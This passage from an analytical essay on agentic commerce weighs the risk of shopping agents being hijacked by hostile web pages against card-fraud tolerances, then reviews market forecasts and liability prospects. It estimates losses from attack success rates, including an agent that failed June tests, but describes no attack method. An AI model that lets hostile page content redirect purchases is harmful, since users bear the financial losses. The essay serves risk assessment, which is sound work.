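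Finally, many of an agent's actions can't be undone. The British reimbursement rules partly solve this for payments, because a victim whose bank covers the loss is almost as well off as one whose payment was reversed. No such rule can help someone whose agent has posted a private medical letter. Permanence seems the most serious of the differences, and it is a reason to let agents shop before letting them handle correspondence.

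### How much loss people would tolerate

Card fraud gives a rough idea of how much loss a payment system can bear while people keep using it. The United States has 26.31% of the world's card volume but 41.87% of the fraud, according to the Nilson Report, and its fraud rate works out at about 10.2 cents per $100. The latest world total available in June 2026 was for 2024. Australia's rate was about 7.2 cents per $100 in the 2025 financial year, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*.

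Banks and shops can afford such losses because cards bring in much more. American merchants paid $172.05 billion in processing fees on $11.24 trillion of purchases in 2023, according to the Nilson Report (2026). That is about $1.53 per $100, or 15 times the American fraud rate, though the fees also pay for rewards, credit and running the system.

A fraud rate of 10.2 cents per $100 allows about 35 cents of fraud on a $340 hotel booking. The table shows the average loss per booking if an agent reads 20 pages to make it. It uses the same invented assumptions as before, with one page in 10,000 hostile now and one in 360 after that share triples each year for three years.

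| Attack success rate | Cost of each hijack | Loss per booking, 1 page in 10,000 hostile | Loss per booking, 1 page in 360 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 | 1 cent | 28 cents |
| 1% | $5,000 | 10 cents | $2.78 |
| Two thirds | $500 | 67 cents | $18.50 |
| Two thirds | $5,000 | $6.67 | $185 |

An agent that resists 99% of attacks and can lose at most $500 per hijack would keep its expected loss within the 35-cent limit even if hostile pages became 28 times as common. If a hijack cost $5,000, the same increase would push the expected loss to eight times the limit. An agent as weak as Atlas was in the June tests would already exceed the limit. Developers also know much more about limiting the loss from a hijack than about preventing one.

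The 35-cent limit is probably too strict in one respect, since card payments remain viable online despite more fraud than in shops. It is also too lenient where customers bear their own losses. Banks and merchants absorb most card fraud and spread it over billions of payments, but if a bank can refuse a refund, one customer can lose $5,000 even when the average loss is 10 cents. The calculation also leaves out private information, which has no price.

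### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts that give a date concern American purchases in 2030. *US Ecommerce 2026*, by Canaves, gives the base case of the market-research firm EMARKETER. The consultancy Bain published its estimate in December 2025, and McKinsey's *The agentic commerce opportunity* contains a much larger one. *Agentic Commerce* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, cites Morgan Stanley's estimate.

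| Forecaster | Forecast for the United States | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER | 3.2% of online retail sales in 2026, 15.8% in 2030 | "AI-driven" sales |
| Bain | $300 billion to $500 billion by 2030, or 15% to 25% of online sales | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete, including retailers' own agents |
| Morgan Stanley | $190 billion to $385 billion by 2030 | Online spending by "agentic shoppers" |
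| McKinsey | Up to $1 trillion by 2030 | Retail revenue that agents "orchestrate" |

Bain and EMARKETER, at least, mostly don't forecast purchases that an agent completes. EMARKETER's forecast is titled *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales*. An assistant that recommends a phone charger on a shop's own site works for the shop and can't empty the customer's bank account.

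Digiday, citing EMARKETER, reported that purchases completed "end to end" by agents in the United States would reach $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion by 2030. The last figure is plainly a mistake, since it implies a thousandfold jump in two years. The obvious correction would be $2.17 billion.

It is much more likely that all the figures should be in trillions. The notes to a November EMARKETER forecast (2026) describe a scenario for all online retail in which the trust and technical barriers to agents have eased. The title of an earlier EMARKETER chart, *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026), also refers to total sales. US online retail sales were $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026),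 or about $1.39 trillion a year, which is close to the series' starting point. And $1.76 trillion growing 11% a year for two years gives $2.17 trillion.

The series therefore shows how much Americans might spend online, with or without agents, if they came to trust agents fully. Lamb's *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales* puts that spending at nearly 12% above EMARKETER's baseline by 2030. This figure assumes that the security problem has largely gone away, and it isn't a forecast of what agents will buy.

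In October 2025, the investor Benaich (2025) predicted in *State of AI Report 2025* that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded this a miss because nobody had established either figure. The nearest evidence was a statement by the founder of Instinct, an agent startup, that it handles about $1 billion of transactions a year, less than 0.1% of American online retail. The series has a respectable record, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts.

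Estimates of online shopping had a similar problem with definitions in 2000. The first official figure was a bit lower than those of research firms such as Jupiter and Forrester (Tweney, 2000), perhaps partly because it left out travel and financial services. Tweney added that the government had less to gain than the firms from publishing inflated numbers.

Forecasts of what AI can do have held up better than the 5% prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable abilities had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, which critics had considered very fast. A later update raised that to about 75%. But even if agents are capable, people won't necessarily shop through them. For agents to complete 15% of online purchases by 2030, their share would have to grow about thirtyfold in four years. Online shopping took more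 than 20 years to grow that much as a share of retail. A share of 1% to 4% in 2029 seems likelier. The lower end assumes that agents' share grows at online shopping's early pace, and the upper end assumes that it doubles every year.

Agent traffic is harder to forecast because many websites can't tell agents from people. The payments consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners reports that AI tools supplied less than 1% of traffic to retail and travel sites in the 2025 holiday season, after growing more than tenfold in 15 months. The share was still below 1% for retailers a year later. If it grows from 1% at 91% a year, the rate Adobe measured this autumn, it will reach about 7% in 2029. But most of these visitors are people following links from AI tools, so the share is a poor predictor of how many pages agents will read.

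Forecasts for security disagree mostly about timing. The Nilson Report projects that card fraud will fall to about 5.8 cents per $100 by 2030. But Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) names autonomous buying agents as a new factor, so the projection may be optimistic. Unmitigated Risk predicts that agents will take off between 2026 and 2028, that a prominent breach through an agent's access to several services will occur around 2028, and that mainstream use will follow between 2029 and 2031. In the same forecast, predictable liability rules don't arrive until about 2035, and a disaster or a deadlock over standards could delay mainstream use until 2034. These dates are one writer's judgement, with no track record behind them.

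The State of AI Report expects faster progress on liability, forecasting that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule for purchases by agents before its 2027 edition. Fewer than half of its past forecasts were outright hits, so this is far from certain. Such a rule would give banks and shops a financial reason to check what agents are doing while agents still make a tiny share of purchases. It wouldn't cover a transfer from a bank account or a leaked email, however, so liability for agents with that kind of access would still depend on a future law or court ruling.
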